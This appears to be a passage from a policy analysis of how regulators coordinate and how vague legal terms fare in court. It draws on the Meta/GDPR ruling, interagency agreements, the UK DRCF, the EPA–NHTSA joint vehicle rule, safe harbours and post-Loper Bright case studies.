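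Advice also has to come early enough to affect the decision. Freeman and Rossi report that the federal ocean agency raised concerns about drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after the drilling regulator had apparently made its decisions.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice set out a duty to consult in a case about Facebook's owner, Meta. Germany's competition authority had ordered the company in 2019 to stop combining users' data from different apps and websites without their voluntary consent. The order relied partly on the GDPR, which data protection authorities enforce, and Meta argued that a competition authority had no power to apply it.

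The court held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company has broken the GDPR, under certain conditions. The competition authority must check whether a data protection authority or the court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, and it may not contradict that ruling. If it is unsure what the ruling means, or if a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult the authorities concerned. It can go ahead if they raise no objection or don't answer within a reasonable time.

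This approach prevents two authorities from reading the GDPR in opposite ways, and it stops a slow authority from blocking a case by staying silent. But both authorities can still pursue the company under their own laws, and "reasonable time" is another vague term. The approach also did little to speed up this case, since Meta withdrew its appeal only in October 2024, more than five years after the German order.

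### Do agencies keep their agreements?

American agencies often divide their work through written agreements called memoranda of understanding. Under a 1954 agreement, normally only one of the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC would start a case over a prescription drug advertisement. Such an agreement can prevent double punishment, and can also end free-riding if it specifies which agency must act.

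Courts generally can't enforce these agreements. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed another, which named different lead agencies, set deadlines and provided for a single record for all of them to use.

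Freeman and Rossi found no central database of such agreements, so nobody knows what share of them agencies follow. They also cite a GAO finding that seven of nine financial regulators had no written policies for coordinating their regulations, even after Dodd-Frank required them to work together. The 71 food safety agreements failed to prevent duplicate inspections, which suggests that agreements are easier to sign than to carry out. Following an agreement can also do harm. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on one to limit the FDIC's access to Washington Mutual.

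Britain's competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct regulators coordinate through a standing body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no statutory powers. The forum ran a pilot service that gave firms free, informal advice from several regulators at once about AI and other digital products. This could help a small firm that doesn't know which regulator to ask, although informal advice does not bind the regulators.

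The evidence for the forum comes mostly from the forum itself. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI and Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) relays the forum's conclusion that such a service can offer significant value to firms and regulators. DRCF's *Delivering impact through cooperation* cites survey responses praising the forum's ability to reach a wide audience and mentions that 150 staff from the four regulators attended a training session. None of this shows whether the regulators' decisions have become more consistent. A better test would be to give each regulator the same hypothetical product and compare their answers over several years.

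### The joint vehicle rule

Agencies can bind themselves more firmly by writing a regulation together. In 2009 American carmakers faced three sets of standards for much the same thing. The road safety agency, NHTSA, regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, the EPA was about to regulate greenhouse gases in grams per mile, and California had its own greenhouse gas standards, which 13 other states had adopted.

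The EPA and NHTSA issued a joint federal rule in 2010 that aimed for an average of 35.5 miles per gallon, or 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, by 2016. Staff from both agencies met regularly, often daily, and set up joint technical teams. They had to reconcile two laws. For example, NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay fines instead of meeting its standard, but the EPA could not. The agencies dealt with this by creating a temporary, easier way to comply for companies that sold few cars. California agreed to treat compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own, and the major carmakers promised not to sue.

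A carmaker could therefore design one range of vehicles for the whole country. Freeman worked on some of the policies in the article while serving in the White House, so this favourable account is partly an insider's. But GAO also found that the agencies had worked together much more closely than before. The White House pushed for the rule, so it is uncertain whether the agencies would have managed it alone.

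The agreement made the two agencies consistent with each other but not over time. In 2020, under a different president, they jointly weakened later standards, and from 2021 they went back to issuing separate rules. Joint rules also take a lot of work. Agencies issued 139 in 2010, or 3.9% of all federal rules. Freeman and Rossi recommend them mainly for requirements that bind firms, where consistency matters most, and prefer informal agreements for sharing staff and information. They think someone above the agencies has to settle serious disagreements.

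### Safe harbours, guidance and expiry dates

A safe harbour is a legal guarantee that certain steps will be enough to satisfy a vague standard. It can correct both too little care and too much. In the earlier example, a firm faces a flat penalty of 60 and knows only that the standard lies between 0 and 100 units of care, so it takes none. If 50 units are guaranteed to suffice, the firm takes exactly 50, because they cost less than the penalty. If the standard lay between 45 and 55 instead, the same guarantee would reduce the firm's care from 55 units to 50.

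But the level of the safe harbour matters a great deal. If it required 70 units, a firm facing the wide range would ignore it and risk the penalty. If it required 20, the firm would take 20, even if the public needed much more protection. Lawmakers also tend to write safe harbours around procedures because these are easy to check, but a firm can complete an impact assessment without making its product any safer. Colorado's safe harbour for AI would have been a useful test, but legislators replaced the law before it took effect.

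Published guidance is quicker to write but easier to withdraw, and the CFPB and the EEOC both withdrew guidance in 2025. American courts give firms some protection against such reversals. Since a 2009 Supreme Court decision, an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation if people have relied on the old policy. This duty protects firms less when an agency starts enforcing a law it had neglected, because the agency may never have had a written policy of ignoring that law. Courts also rarely review a decision not to bring a case.

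Lawmakers can be clearer about what they are delegating even when they can't settle the details. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) offers a model clause that lists what an agency's regulations must cover, gives the agency 18 months to write them and ends the power after ten years unless Congress renews it. Montana already requires its legislature to say what an agency's rules may and may not contain. When an EU law delegates the power to write regulations to the European Commission, it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and either the Parliament or the Council can block a regulation before it takes effect.

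A law can carefully define who may regulate and still leave some duties vague. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy".

An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a vague term, but they may fail to act in time. The federal programme that protected dangerous chemical plants against terrorism lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate, and inspectors lost their authority. A safer design would make only the vague term expire and put a default definition in its place. Legislators who disliked the default would have a reason to agree on a better definition, and the public would stay protected in the meantime.

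The usual objection to precise law is that it dates quickly and invites evasion. American accounting guidance once let a company keep certain partnerships off its books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of their capital, and the energy company Enron designed partnerships around that figure to hide its debts. Similarly, a law that covered only AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

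Lawmakers can back a precise rule with a general standard, so that a firm can't escape the law by staying just below a numerical threshold. This brings back some uncertainty, but mainly for firms close to the threshold. Lawmakers can also let an agency update the threshold on a fixed schedule to keep it current. General standards go out of date too, as the rulings that give them meaning age.

### Courts after *Loper Bright*

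Until 2024, an American agency could supply some of this clarity itself. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may learn from an agency's experience.

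The court left an exception for laws whose best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion. The justices mentioned laws that tell an agency to define a term and laws that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, judges check that the agency has stayed within its powers and reasoned properly.

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 cases from the first 14 months.

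| How the court dealt with the term | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled it | 5 | 5 |
| It was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| It gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Agencies did far better in court when judges found that Congress had given them discretion, but this does not prove that broad wording caused the victories. A judge who already agrees with an agency may be more willing to find discretion. Goodwin and Holm note that judges could arguably have read some other terms as granting discretion too, but did not.

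For comparison, Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes between 2003 and 2013. The 57% figure is not directly comparable because the two studies cover different courts and disputes. Goodwin and Holm work for a group that favours strong regulation. A critic of *Chevron* accepts their figures in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), but sees the lower success rate as a sign that judges are doing their job.

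Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found that in the first six months after the *Loper Bright* decision, federal courts struck down almost 84% of the new rules they reviewed but upheld other agency actions more than 60% of the time. Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway.

Evidence from a much longer period suggests caution about blaming or crediting the deference doctrine. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models to classify about 500,000 published cases from 1875 to 2020 and found no consistent link between the rules on deference and how often agencies won. Busy judges have reason to defer in routine cases whatever the doctrine, and they can usually find a way around it in cases they care about. Agencies may also make bolder claims when they expect deference, which would hide a real effect. The data end before *Loper Bright*,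 so they cannot show whether that ruling will change how often agencies win.

### Is it still worth leaving a term vague?

*Loper Bright* makes it matter more whether a vague term is broad or ambiguous. Goodson (2025) distinguishes clearly broad terms, which still leave agencies wide latitude, from merely ambiguous ones, which no longer earn deference. A power to require "appropriate" safety measures is broad, while "waters of the United States" is ambiguous, so judges now decide what it covers. Lawmakers can still let an agency fill in the details, but they should say so openly. If they leave a word unclear because they can't agree, judges will decide what it means.

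That may not deter legislators from writing ambiguous laws, since rival factions can still claim victory over an ambiguous word when a court will interpret it. Schmitt (2025), in *Post-Chevron Working Group Report*, complained that Congress had "sat on its hands" since the ruling, and the Foundation for American Innovation reported in August 2026 that no chamber, committee or drafting office had changed how it delegates power.

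Firms may gain some stability, because a new administration can't easily replace a reading of a statute that a court has declared the best one, but the gain could be modest. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack found that agencies had rarely reversed readings that one leading appeals court had upheld under *Chevron*. Their study does not count changes to readings that no court had tested, which firms also have to plan around.

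Where several agencies share a law, judges could use the overlap to clarify it. According to Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection*, Catherine Sharkey proposed in 2013 that a court reviewing one agency's interpretation should ask the other agencies for theirs and defer more readily if they agreed. Such agreement can no longer bind a court, but it could still persuade one, especially if the agencies have different purposes and reached the same view separately. It would be less persuasive if the White House had told them all what position to take.

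*Loper Bright* does much less to reduce uneven enforcement. The SEC could drop its case against Coinbase without asking a judge to accept a new reading of the law, and a later SEC could sue a similar company under the same test. The ruling also generally does not govern how state courts treat state agencies' readings of state law, as Craig points out, so it settles little about the AI laws that California, New York and Colorado have passed.
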